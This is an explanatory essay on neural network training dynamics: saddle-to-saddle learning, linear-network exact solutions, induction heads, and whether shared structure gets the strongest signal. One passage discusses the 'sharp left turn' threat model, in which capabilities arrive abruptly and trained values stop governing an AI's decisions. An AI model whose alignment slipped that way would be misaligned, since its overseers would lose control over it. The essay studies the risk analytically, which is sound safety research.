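# Does learning the strongest signal first mean that general structure is learned early and gradually?

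## What is the disagreement about?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit the data. The network tends to learn the strongest regularities in the data first, but people disagree about what this implies for its most general abilities. One view is that whatever helps with many tasks is learned early and improves gradually. The opposing view is that the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems appears late and suddenly, however useful it is.

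### How training works

The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over the training data. It is like a penalty score for a weather forecaster, in which confident errors count more. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by repeatedly making the small change to the weights that would reduce it fastest. It uses only the local slope, like a walker in thick fog who gets down a hill by feeling for the steepest way down. The *signal* for a given structure is how strongly the loss pushes the network, in its present state, to acquire that structure.

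A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which the network processes a huge amount of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). This is like covering the rest of a sentence and guessing the next word.

A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls. Plateaus often occur near a *saddle point*, where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions, as at the top of a mountain pass, where the ground is level but the road leads down on both sides. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) analyses training that passes near one saddle point after another, so that plateaus alternate with rapid drops in loss. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

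A *circuit* is a group of parts inside a network that together carry out one computation. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a task from its input alone, without any change to its weights, much as a person might decode a word after seeing three others next to their coded versions.

The best-known circuit of this kind is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed it as the main source of in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a text has already contained "Mrs Dursley", the circuit makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It needs two attention heads, which are parts of the model that move information between positions in the text. The first marks each token with the token before it. The second looks for an earlier token whose mark matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. The second head has no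 marks to match until the first head produces them.

### The two arguments

*General structure* here means any regularity that helps on many tasks, from word frequencies to abstract rules. The term *general reasoning algorithm* is much narrower and means a procedure inside a network that can solve unfamiliar problems across many domains. The argument that general reasoning is learned early goes as follows.

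1. Gradient descent learns the structures with the strongest signal first.
2. A structure that many tasks share receives signal from all of them, so its combined signal is the strongest.
3. General reasoning is a structure that many tasks share.
4. General reasoning therefore appears early in training and grows gradually.

The premises have different origins. The first comes from a mathematical result about deep linear networks, which are simplified networks that only multiply matrices. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) recounts that if these networks start with small weights, they learn the independent patterns in their target from strongest to weakest.

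The second premise draws on work about how often a skill is useful. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explained why models improve smoothly as they grow by supposing that networks learn discrete skills, starting with the most used. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent puzzles, one of which appeared ten times as often and so gave ten times the signal. The network learned the frequent puzzle first, but the rare one took only about twice as long, so even here signal strength predicted the order of learning better than the timing.

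Nate Soares made a claim close to the third premise in *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 essay on AI risk. He wrote that many different training scenarios teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. But he expected a sudden leap in ability, and the premise alone does not imply that general structure is learned gradually.

The opposing argument looks at how such an algorithm would have to come together.

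1. A general reasoning algorithm has several components, and it lowers the loss only once they work together.
2. While components are missing, improving any one of them hardly changes the loss, so the signal for the algorithm is near zero.
3. Gradient descent is slow to acquire anything whose signal is near zero, so the algorithm comes late.
4. Once the components partly work, an improvement in one makes improvements in the others worth more. The signal then grows quickly, and the algorithm arrives abruptly.

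A simple example illustrates the second and fourth steps. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, and the correct output is 1. When both weights are 0.01, adding 0.1 to one of them raises the output by 0.001. When both are 0.5, the same addition raises it by 0.05, fifty times as much, even though reaching the correct output is equally useful in both cases.

Both arguments rest on the premise that gradient descent first learns whatever has the strongest signal. They differ on whether general reasoning has a strong signal before the model can do any of it. Theories that order skills by frequency tend to overlook this question, because they usually treat each skill as a separate contribution to the loss. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quantization model for leaving the dependencies between skills largely unexplored. These dependencies matter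 because the argument against early, gradual learning requires them. If reasoning depends on components that don't lower the loss on their own, how often it is used is a poor guide to when it will appear.

The answer matters for safety because developers train models to be honest, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and if general reasoning arrives late and all at once, values trained into the earlier system may not govern the later one. Soares predicted such an event, a "sharp left turn" in which capabilities suddenly improve and alignment doesn't keep up. The essay *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* proposes a mechanism in which gradient descent builds the machinery of general intelligence piece by piece, the pieces suddenly start working together, and the habits that earlier training instilled lose direct control over decisions. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* reviews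 this case alongside the opposite one, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. Values might carry over even if general reasoning arrived abruptly, so abrupt arrival would not settle that dispute. But there would be much less reason to worry if general reasoning arrived early and gradually, because training in values would then act on a system that could already reason.

### Three things the first argument runs together

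The conclusion "early and gradually" makes two claims. *Early* is about when a network learns a structure relative to other structures, and *gradually* is about how long the change takes compared with the wait before it. A network can learn a structure first and still learn it abruptly. In the linear networks that Zhang and colleagues studied, the strongest direction in the data grows first, yet the loss stays on a plateau before it drops. Starting training from larger weights shortened the plateaus but roughly preserved the order, since at intermediate weight sizes the network still learned simpler solutions before more complex ones. It is less certain how far this extends, because *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout the training of deeper networks as an open problem.

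Whether a change looks gradual also depends on what one measures. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small logic puzzles that appeared at different rates. The loss on each puzzle fell sharply at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly, in a transition about 23 times as broad as a typical puzzle's. One therefore cannot infer from a smooth loss curve that each ability grew smoothly.

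Conversely, steady pressure can produce a sudden change in behaviour. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the training examples that contributed to induction heads and found them spread evenly across training, although the heads formed suddenly. Anyone who claims that learning is gradual therefore has to specify whether they mean the pressure or the behaviour.

The first argument also treats general structure as if it were a general reasoning algorithm. Knowing that "the" is common and "thespian" is rare helps with every sentence in the training text. In that sense nothing is more general, but it is also about as far from reasoning as a language model's knowledge can get. Induction heads are somewhat closer to reasoning, since their rule applies to any pair of tokens and so is a small algorithm rather than a table of facts. In its basic form, though, the rule only continues a repetition.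 *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* describes a far more demanding capacity, the ability to build a model of any new kind of situation and plan with it. Evidence that word frequencies are learned early shows that *some* general structure is learned early. To extend that conclusion to reasoning, we need a further reason to think the two are alike in the respects that govern learning.

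The remaining confusion is between the signal at the start of training and the total benefit at the end. Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network that must compute *x*⁸. Even if every training example requires it, computing *x*⁸ directly may be much harder than learning to square a number and then squaring three times over. They estimate the time that a network needs to acquire a skill as

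time ∝ difficulty ÷ demand,

where demand is the share of examples that require the skill, and difficulty is how hard the skill is to acquire *given what the network can already do*. A skill that every example needs, but which is a hundred times as difficult as some other, will come after that other skill even if only one example in ten calls for it: the times are in the ratio 100 to 10.

When many tasks share a skill, demand for it rises, but that alone does not make it less difficult. Difficulty can also change during training, since *x*⁸ becomes much easier once the network has learned squaring. Among Minniti and colleagues' puzzles of equal difficulty, demand predicted the order of learning well, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between how frequent a puzzle was and how late the network learned it. The formula relies on strong simplifications, including the assumption that a network either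 has a skill or lacks it, so the theory builds in abruptness. But its main lesson, that the strongest signal can change during training, does not depend on that assumption.

### Early or late, gradual or abrupt

Since timing and pace are separate questions, there are four possible combinations. Networks show all of them.

| | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Word frequencies, then short word sequences | Induction heads |
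| **Late** | Rarely mentioned facts | A linear rule inferred from examples in the input |

Word frequencies fit the first argument best. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 saved stages of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early on, the models' predictions follow the frequencies of single words. They then shift towards the statistics of word pairs and later of longer sequences, while their fit to the shorter sequences weakens. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found an internal encoding of word frequency in the openly available Pythia models. This encoding is absent at the start of training and in place within a few thousand steps.

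Induction heads also form early, but the change is sharper. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), before they form the model relies on token frequencies and gains nothing from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through a large training run, and over three quarters of the final in-context learning appeared in that window. The window is about as long as the training before it, so on these figures the change is abrupt relative to the whole run but less so relative to what came before. The larger models were also saved at only 15 points in training, which makes the timing less precise. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) saved their models much more often during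 the first billion tokens and again saw an abrupt rise. They could predict its timing from the amount of text in each training step, whatever the model's size.

The number of facts a model knows, by contrast, grows gradually. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model recalls many frequently mentioned facts early in pretraining, and that frequency strongly predicts recall. Models learn rare facts only after enough mentions accumulate. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed invented biographies of 20,000 people into web text and controlled how often each person appeared. Their models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall climbed over a range of about 10 to 100 appearances. The models of *LMEnt* (2025), a toolkit for tracing knowledge back to training text, learned and forgot facts throughout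 pretraining, and the largest share of newly learned facts came in the last 20,000 steps. A model may still become able to recall any single fact suddenly, and Lu and Zhang's mathematical model assumes that recall begins when accumulated progress crosses a threshold.

The example of late, abrupt learning comes from a small, artificial task. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) gave a network sequences of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, a new one for each sequence, and trained it to predict the next output. When this was the only task, the network spent about 35,600 steps on a plateau and finished learning by step 41,100, so the abrupt change took less than a sixth as long as the plateau. During the plateau, the network had already learned a simpler solution that left most of the loss in place. Its answers closely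 matched the best guess possible without using the examples in the sequence. Kim and colleagues also trained a network separately on each of two other tasks, which required it to tell whether a hidden set of two or three yes-or-no inputs contained an even or odd number of yeses. On both, it stayed on the plateau for the full million steps.

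## Is the strongest signal learned first, and does it arrive gradually?

Both arguments assume that gradient descent first learns whatever has the strongest signal. This assumption comes from a network simple enough to solve exactly. That network does learn the strongest pattern first, but abruptly, not gradually. The order in which it learns patterns depends mainly on the data, and how abruptly it learns them depends on its initial weights.

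### A network that one can solve exactly

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a linear network with two layers of weights. The network multiplies its input by one matrix to get the values of some *hidden units*, then multiplies those by a second matrix to get its output. Two such multiplications are equivalent to one, so the extra layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns.

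In an example from their later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the network receives one of four living things (a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose) and learns to output its properties. All four share one property. The animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item also has a property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly.

The *input-output correlation matrix* records how strongly each property goes with each item. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent patterns called *modes*, each linking a group of inputs to a group of outputs. A mode's strength *s* is its singular value. In the example, the strongest mode captures what the four items have in common. The next separates animals from plants. Of the two weakest, one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak from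 the rose. The four strengths are in the ratio 2.6 : 1.7 : 1 : 1.

Let *u* be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far, from almost nothing at the start to *s* at the end. It is the product of two numbers, *c* for the first layer and *d* for the second. Gradient descent pushes each of them in proportion to the remaining error *and* to the size of the other:

d*c*/d*t* = *d*(*s* − *cd*)

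d*d*/d*t* = *c*(*s* − *cd*)

If the network starts from small random weights, *c* and *d* are roughly equal. The product *u* = *cd* then follows a single equation:

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

The factor *s* − *u* is what the network still has to learn, and it slows learning near the end. The factor *u* slows learning at the beginning, as in the earlier example of two small weights multiplied together. For a mode of strength 1, learning is 250 times as fast at *u* = 0.5 as at *u* = 0.001.

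The derivation, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli give in full in their *Supplementary Information*, assumes small training steps and *whitened* inputs, meaning inputs that are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. It also assumes that the modes do not interfere with each other, which is approximately true for small random weights.

If *u*₀ is the starting value, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

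*u*(*t*) = *s* ÷ [1 + (*s*/*u*₀ − 1)e^(−2*st*)]

Two times describe this curve. The *half-way time* is when *u* reaches half of *s*, and the *rise time* is how long *u* takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of *s*:

half-way time = ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1) ÷ 2*s*

rise time = ln(81) ÷ 2*s*

| Strength *s* | Start *u*₀ | Half-way time | Rise time | Rise ÷ half-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
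| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45 | 2.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 11.0 | 8.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 2.20 | 0.32 |

### What sets the order and what sets the abruptness

The first three rows of the table show that the modes are learned in order of strength. The strongest is 90 per cent complete at time 1.3, the middle one doesn't reach 10 per cent until time 2.4, and the loss hardly changes in between. The strongest mode also accounts for 94 per cent of the loss that the three modes can remove, because a mode's share grows with the square of its strength. The other two are therefore hard to see in the loss curve alone.

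The last row has the same mode as the second row but starts from a value a thousand times smaller. The wait doubles from 3.45 to 6.91, while the rise still takes 2.20. The data are the same in both cases, so we cannot use a mode's strength alone to predict how abruptly it will arrive.

The table's last column gives the rise time divided by the half-way time. This ratio equals ln(81) ÷ ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1), which depends only on how many times larger the mode has to grow. If all modes start from the same small value, the strongest has to grow by the largest factor. It therefore has the most abrupt rise relative to its wait, as well as being the first to arrive. Even in the network that the argument's first premise comes from, being learned early doesn't imply being learned gradually.

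With starting values like those in the table, though, a two-layer linear network learns each mode along a fairly gentle S-curve. Saxe and colleagues prove that the rise becomes a vanishing fraction of the total learning time as the starting weights shrink to zero, but the wait before the rise grows only logarithmically as the starting value *u*₀ falls. For the rise to last a tenth as long as the half-way time, *u*₀ would have to be about 10¹⁹ times smaller than *s*.

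The same logarithm makes the order in which modes are learned robust to differences in their starting values. If a mode of strength 1 starts at 0.000001, a mode half as strong would need to start about 500 times higher to reach its halfway point at the same time.

The order comes from the layers multiplying each other and is not a general law of gradient descent. With a single layer of weights and whitened inputs, each mode follows d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u*. A mode that starts near zero reaches its half-way point at about time 0.69, however strong it is. There is also no slow start, because how fast a single layer learns doesn't depend on the size of another layer's weights. Saxe and colleagues say that a shallow network learns essentially all modes at the same time.

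Learning in order of strength can also make a network temporarily worse at particular questions. In the animals-and-plants example, the two-layer network at first predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, because it has learned the broad modes that the salmon shares with the canary but not yet the mode that distinguishes them. The prediction weakens again once the network learns that mode.

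### When the inputs are uneven

Real inputs are rarely whitened, and when they aren't, a mode's strength is not enough to predict when the network will learn it. Saxe and colleagues extended the solution to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, as long as those directions line up with the modes. The learning time is then roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (*s* × *λ*), where *λ* is the variance of the input along the mode.

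Saxe and colleagues give the example of a network that has to output how much wider than tall a rectangle is. If width and height are strongly correlated, most of the rectangles are nearly square, and the difference between width and height varies very little. They rescaled the correct answers to always have the same spread, so learning the task can reduce the loss by the same total amount at every level of correlation. But the learning time grows as (1 − *ρ*)^(−3/2), where *ρ* is the correlation between width and height. At a correlation of 0.9, learning takes about 32 times as long as with no correlation.

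This case clearly shows how the benefit at the end of training can differ from the signal at the start. The reward for solving the task is the same, but the feature the network needs is faint in the input, so training pushes the network only weakly towards using it. The solution for a single mode doesn't settle whether sharing a structure between tasks makes *s* itself larger.

### Why many networks learn in stages

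The exact solution covers only linear networks, but many other kinds of network show the same alternation of plateaus and sudden drops. Zhang and colleagues (December 2025, later at ICLR 2026) offer a single explanation for this pattern. They treat a layer as a sum of *units*, which can be hidden neurons, attention heads, or convolutional kernels (small filters that the network slides across its input). Their explanation combines three ideas.

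The first concerns where training can stall. If a network with one unit has learned as much as a single unit can, adding a second unit whose weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged, and training doesn't move the new unit's weights. Changing only its outgoing weights has no effect because the unit is inactive, and changing only its incoming weights has no effect because its outgoing weights are zero. The wider network is therefore stuck at the narrower network's best solution. This is usually a saddle point, because the loss could fall if both sets of weights moved away from zero together. By the same reasoning, the best two-unit solution is a stalling point for a three-unit network, and so on for wider networks. Zhang and colleagues call these *embedded* fixed points, since each small network's solution sits inside the larger network's set of possible weights.

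Invariant manifolds explain how a large network can act like a small one for a long time. An *invariant manifold* is a set of weight settings that training never leaves once it has entered. If two units have identical weights, gradient descent changes both in the same way, so they stay identical. A unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. On such a manifold, a network with a hundred units may be able to compute only what a network with one or two units could. Zhang and colleagues call the smaller number its *effective* width.

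A real network starts from random weights, so it is never exactly on one of these manifolds. The third idea is that the network stays close to one if some part of it grows much faster than the rest as it leaves a saddle. One stage of training then goes as follows.

1. The network sits near a saddle, and the loss is on a plateau.
2. One direction or unit outgrows the others, so the network behaves as if it had one more unit than before.
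3. The loss drops quickly as the network approaches the best solution for that effective width.
4. That solution is another saddle, unless it already fits the data, and the process repeats.

In a linear network, the extra unit usually adds one more mode. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, it adds one more kink to the function the network computes. In an attention layer, it adds one more working head.

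Zhang and colleagues checked the account on images of handwritten digits. They trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, starting from tiny weights, to tell two digits apart. The loss dropped abruptly twice, each time as one more singular value grew in the first layer's weights. The plateau between the drops was longer for pairs that are harder to distinguish. The signal strengths that govern the two plateaus are 4.20 and 3.90 for 0 and 1, and 4.62 and 1.38 for 3 and 5. The second drop for 3 and 5 therefore depends on a much weaker signal and takes longer to occur.

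### When chance sets the order

The third idea depends on one part of the network outgrowing the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that this happens for different reasons in linear networks and in attention layers, a difference that matters for any argument based on signal strength.

A linear network learns in distinct stages only if the modes in the data have clearly different strengths. While the weights are small, each mode grows exponentially at a rate equal to its strength, and all the hidden units grow together along the strongest mode. Suppose the weights start at size *ε* and the two strongest modes have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂. By the time the strongest mode has grown to a size of about 1, the weights for the second are of the order of *ε*^(1 − *s*₂/*s*₁). If *ε* is 0.001 and the second mode is a quarter as strong as the first, this is about 0.006, so the first mode is learned well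 before the second. If the second mode is nine tenths as strong, it is about 0.5, and the two are learned almost together.

In an attention layer, the cause is the starting weights. Zhang and colleagues analysed *linear self-attention*, a simplified version without the step that turns a head's scores into proportions. A head's effect is a product of three sets of weights instead of two, so growth depends even more on the weights' current size. They illustrate this with the equation d*v*/d*t* = *v*², where *v* is the size of a head's weights.

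Suppose one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, and both have the same signal in the data. Under this equation, when the first head reaches 1, the second has grown only to about 0.0196. Under exponential growth, as in the linear network, the second would have reached 0.5. A small chance difference in starting size therefore produces a long gap between one head and the next.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training both types of network on three patterns and varying how unequal the patterns' strengths were. When the strengths were equal, the linear network kept only its first plateau and then learned everything in a single drop in loss. The attention layer's plateaus became shorter but didn't disappear. Adding units barely changed the linear network's learning curve, while adding heads shortened the attention layer's plateaus. With more heads, the largest random starting values lie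 closer together, so the next head takes less time to catch up.

Signal strength still matters in attention, since more unequal strengths made the plateaus longer there too. But a larger starting size makes up for a weaker signal much more easily than in the linear case. If we add a signal strength *s* to the illustrative equation, so that d*v*/d*t* = *sv*², a head that starts at size *v*₀ takes off at about time 1 ÷ (*s* × *v*₀). A head with half the signal then needs to start only twice as large to take off at the same time, compared with about 500 times as large in the linear example above.

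One could still say that the strongest signal is learned first, because a head that starts with larger weights receives a stronger push. But this makes the premise less useful for predicting the order of learning from the data, because counting how many tasks rely on a structure doesn't show which heads started with larger weights.

### When the stages disappear

Stage-like learning depends on conditions that a network may not meet, the most important being small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that large random weights almost always put the network far from every invariant manifold, so training doesn't pass near the saddles and shows no plateaus.

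When a network starts with large enough weights, its training can resemble that of a much simpler model that is linear in its weights. Researchers call this the *kernel regime*. The network still learns some patterns faster than others, according to a measure of strength that depends on both the network and the data. But the loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly, with no plateaus.

Learning in stages does not strictly require small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks with *large* weights arranged to have a low effective width, plus a small random disturbance. The loss dropped immediately and plateaued only before the later stages, so a smooth start does not guarantee that later learning will be smooth.

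Linear networks have no intermediate plateaus when the signals are equally strong, as the experiment above showed. The plateaus also disappear when a single unit can fit the data. For example, a linear network with one output has no intermediate plateaus because it encounters no further saddles after escaping its starting point.

The type of neuron also matters. A *tanh* neuron responds almost linearly to small inputs and levels off for large ones. A network of these neurons that starts with small weights therefore learns like a linear network at first, and its weights line up along one direction. But because the response bends, neurons with proportional weights don't stay proportional, and the network has no invariant manifold to follow. Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks don't generally go from saddle to saddle, and their theory doesn't cover what happens after the first drop.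 In early simulations, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli saw a tanh network learn much like the linear solution, but they cautioned that this probably depends on the problem.

The analysis also assumes that the data contain some signal for the small network to follow at the start. If the relevant correlation is exactly zero, there is no *s* to determine how fast the network learns. The later question about abilities that help only when all their parts exist depends on cases like this.

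### How far the results extend to deeper networks

The mathematical support is uneven. Zhang and colleagues prove that the embedded fixed points and invariant manifolds exist in networks of any depth. Their results about which part grows fastest apply only to two-layer networks, under a simplified version of the equations that holds near the starting point. They support the claim that training then moves along the manifolds from one saddle to another with informal reasoning and simulations.

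According to Zhang and colleagues' review, researchers have proved the whole sequence of saddles only for *diagonal* linear networks, in which each input has its own separate chain of weights, in the limit of very small starting weights, and for ordinary linear networks with whitened inputs and a starting point already aligned with the modes. Without those assumptions, researchers understand the visit to the first saddle well, but not the visits to later ones.

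For deep linear networks under the favourable assumptions, one can still calculate what extra layers do. Saxe and colleagues derived an equation for any number of layers, and with three matrices of weights it becomes

d*u*/d*t* = 3*u*^(4/3)(*s* − *u*).

They started their comparison from *u*₀ = 0.02 and concluded that extra depth slows learning modestly without changing its character. Depth makes a much larger difference when the starting value is smaller. For a mode of strength 1 that starts at 0.001, the equation gives a half-way time of about 9.1 and a rise time of about 2.0. Starting at 0.000001 raises the half-way time to about 99 and leaves the rise time at 2.0. The rise takes 2 per cent as long as the half-way time, compared with 32 per cent in the two-layer network. Strength still sets the order among modes that start at the same value, but each one arrives far more abruptly than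 in the two-layer network.

Deep ReLU networks are closer to the ones people use. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analysed how such a network leaves its first saddle, where all the weights are zero. They looked for *escape directions*, along which the weights grow without changing their proportions, and studied the one with the fastest growth.

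They proved that in this fastest direction the deeper layers are approximately *rank one*, meaning that a single pattern dominates each layer's weights. This dominance grows at least in proportion to the fourth root of the layer's position, so the guarantee at layer 16 is only twice as strong as the same formula would give at layer 1. They haven't proved that gradient descent always finds this direction of escape.

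A deep network's first step can involve more than one new pattern at once, at least near the input. Bantzis and colleagues built a problem with eight points on a circle and alternating labels. In a three-layer network, the fastest escape with a single pattern in every layer has a speed of about 0.41, while one with two patterns in the first layer reaches 0.5. Wider networks were more likely to escape the faster way.

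Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits and saw two distinct plateaus. After the first, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in the last three. By the end of training, a second dominant value had appeared. From this and the theory, they conjecture that deep ReLU networks move through a series of saddles, with more patterns passing through the network's narrowest point at each stage.

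Depth also affects how visible the stages are. The six-layer network had more distinct plateaus than a four-layer one, and Bantzis and colleagues suggest that in ReLU networks clear stages may require many layers as well as small weights. Their equations also show how depth affects the wait before the first escape. If the weights already point along an escape direction, halving their starting size adds a fixed amount to the wait in a two-layer network but makes it about 16 times as long in a six-layer network.

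Language models also have *skip connections*, which let information bypass a layer. Zhang and colleagues simulated four-layer linear and ReLU networks with and without them. All the networks still learned in stages, but those that could skip more layers learned faster, because the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others learned. The loss of a small linear transformer, which combines an attention layer with ordinary ones, also went through plateaus and drops. Zhang and colleagues leave open which layers of a full-sized transformer take on new units at each stage, and whether such a network might grow by bringing whole layers into use.

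## Does being shared across many tasks make a structure's signal the strongest?

The rule that strong signals are learned first implies that general structure is learned early only if general structure has a strong signal. The argument assumes it does, because every task that uses the structure adds to its signal. In a linear network, this is correct when the tasks use the same input feature, but not when they share only an abstract rule, as reasoning tasks often do. In trained networks, the strongest early signals also tend to come from shallow structure, such as the average answer or word frequencies.

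### One feature shared by a hundred tasks

Suppose a two-layer linear network learns *K* tasks at once, with a separate output for each. The correct output for each task is the sum of an input feature that all the tasks share, with weight 1, and a feature that only that task uses, with weight *c*. If the inputs are whitened, the exact solution applies.

The input-output correlation matrix has a row for each task, with a 1 in the column for the shared feature and a *c* in the column for the task's own feature. Its singular values are

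√(*K* + *c*²), which occurs once, and *c*, which occurs *K* − 1 times.

With 100 tasks and *c* = 3, the strengths are 10.4 and 3. The shared feature accounts for only a tenth of the variance in each task's output, so a network trained on one task would gain little from learning it. But together, the 100 tasks produce a mode more than three times as strong as any other, and the shared feature makes up 92 per cent of that mode's squared input weights.

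The table gives the half-way times when every mode starts at 0.001.

| Tasks | Strength of the shared mode | Strength of the others | Half-way time, shared | Half-way time, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 3 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 3 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 31.8 | 3 | 0.16 | 1.33 |

With 100 tasks, the shared mode is learned three times as fast as the others. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, this factor rises towards 3.5, the ratio of the shared mode's strength to that of the others. The advantage grows slowly because the shared mode's strength increases only with the square root of the number of tasks. It is twice as strong as the others with 27 tasks, but it takes 891 tasks to make it ten times as strong.

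A reader of the loss curve could easily miss the point where the network learns the shared mode. With 100 tasks, that mode accounts for 11 per cent of the loss that the network can remove. The 99 weaker modes, which the network learns together later, account for the rest.

All these times are relative. If each training example belongs to just one task, every mode takes *K* times as long to learn, but the order and the ratios stay the same. Sharing causes a feature to be learned before competing features, but not necessarily after little training.

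### Breadth and clarity

Saxe and colleagues found a similar pattern for categories in their theory of semantic development. They generated data by passing features down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance that a feature changes along each branch. As in the canary and salmon example, the broader divisions have larger singular values and are learned first. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network showed the same order.

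How widely a category applies is only part of what makes it strong. Saxe and colleagues also analysed categories hidden among random features, and found that learning depends on a single quantity, which they call coherence:

coherence = clarity × (items in the category × features in the category) ÷ √(all items × all features)

Clarity is (*p* − *q*)² ÷ *q*(1 − *q*), where *p* is how often a feature of the category appears in its members and *q* is how often features appear elsewhere. If 40 per cent of members have each feature and 10 per cent of other items do, clarity is 1. The network does not learn a category if its coherence is 1 or less. In a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category with a clarity of 1 has a coherence of 1.26 if it has 40 items and 40 features, so the network learns it. If it has 30 items and 30 features, its coherence is 0.71, so the network doesn't learn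 it. If only 25 per cent of members have each feature, clarity falls to 0.25, and the category needs four times as many pairs of items and features to have the same coherence.

A network can therefore learn a narrow, clear regularity before a broad but faint one. This can happen even in a hierarchy, where broad distinctions are usually learned first. If the narrow categories within a broad one are strongly unlike each other, the distinctions between them get the larger singular values and the network learns them first.

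ReLU networks also favour shared structure when it is clear enough. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained such a network to list the properties of objects in three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. The network developed no neurons specific to one context, although giving each context its own group of neurons would have been an obvious solution. Its training matched that of four linear pathways, each switched on for certain inputs. One pathway was active in all contexts and learned the average response. The other three were each active in two contexts and corrected the remaining errors.

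This arrangement learned faster than any other the network could have implemented. Jarvis and colleagues ruled out some of the alternatives by proof and the remaining ones by simulation. With four or five contexts, each correcting pathway was active in all contexts but one, so each was reused more as contexts were added. In a version with a second hidden layer, the common pathway formed around the 500th pass through the data and the correcting pathways around the 12,000th.

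A smaller experiment by the same group had the opposite result. The network had to sort four points into two classes. It could use one coordinate, which separated the classes by a gap of 2Δ, or a combination of the other two. The first solution needed two pathways, each shared by two points, and the second needed a separate pathway for every point. The network learned whichever solution was faster to learn, which was the one with separate pathways when Δ was below about 0.82.

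### The same rule on different inputs

If each task in the hundred-task example instead gets its own copy of the first feature, the tasks no longer have any input in common. A person who looked at all hundred would say that they follow the same rule, which is to add the first feature to three times the second.

The correlation matrix splits into a hundred separate blocks, one for each task, so it does not reflect the fact that the tasks share a rule. Every block has a singular value of √(1 + *c*²), or about 3.2, which is what a single task would have on its own, however many tasks there are. All hundred modes reach their half-way point together at time 1.27. The network learns the rule a hundred times in parallel, and learning it for one task does not help with the others.

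Many abstract rules are like this. If Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, then Ann is older than Carl, and the same rule applies to the weights of stones or the ranks of officers. These cases produce one combined signal, as the premise about sharing assumes, only if the network represents ages, weights and ranks in a common form. As long as it represents them in unrelated ways, each case strengthens only its own connections. If the network develops a common form, the later layers receive the same input whichever subject the text is about, and the signals add up as they did in the first calculation. An abstract rule's signal can therefore be weak early in training and strong later, even if the data stay the same.

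Tasks in ordinary text are seldom completely separate, because they share a vocabulary. A shared output strengthens a mode just as a shared input does, since transposing a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged. But a mode that links many inputs to one output word captures only that the word is likely, not the relation that makes it correct.

Shared inputs also appear to matter for transfer between tasks. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, studied how much a linear network gains on one task from learning a second at the same time. The tasks shared input units but had separate outputs, and the training data were noisy. The benefit depended on the strengths of the tasks and how closely their relevant input features were aligned, but not on what the network had to output in response to those features.

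In one case, the first task's signal was too weak for the network to learn the task alone, but the network could learn it alongside a strong task with aligned features. The network learned a task with a moderate signal better alongside a well-aligned task and worse alongside a poorly aligned one. Lampinen and Ganguli saw qualitatively similar effects in nonlinear networks. However, they measured the lowest error on new data, so their result supports the point about aligned inputs but doesn't directly test which structure a network learns first.

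### When a common layer does the work

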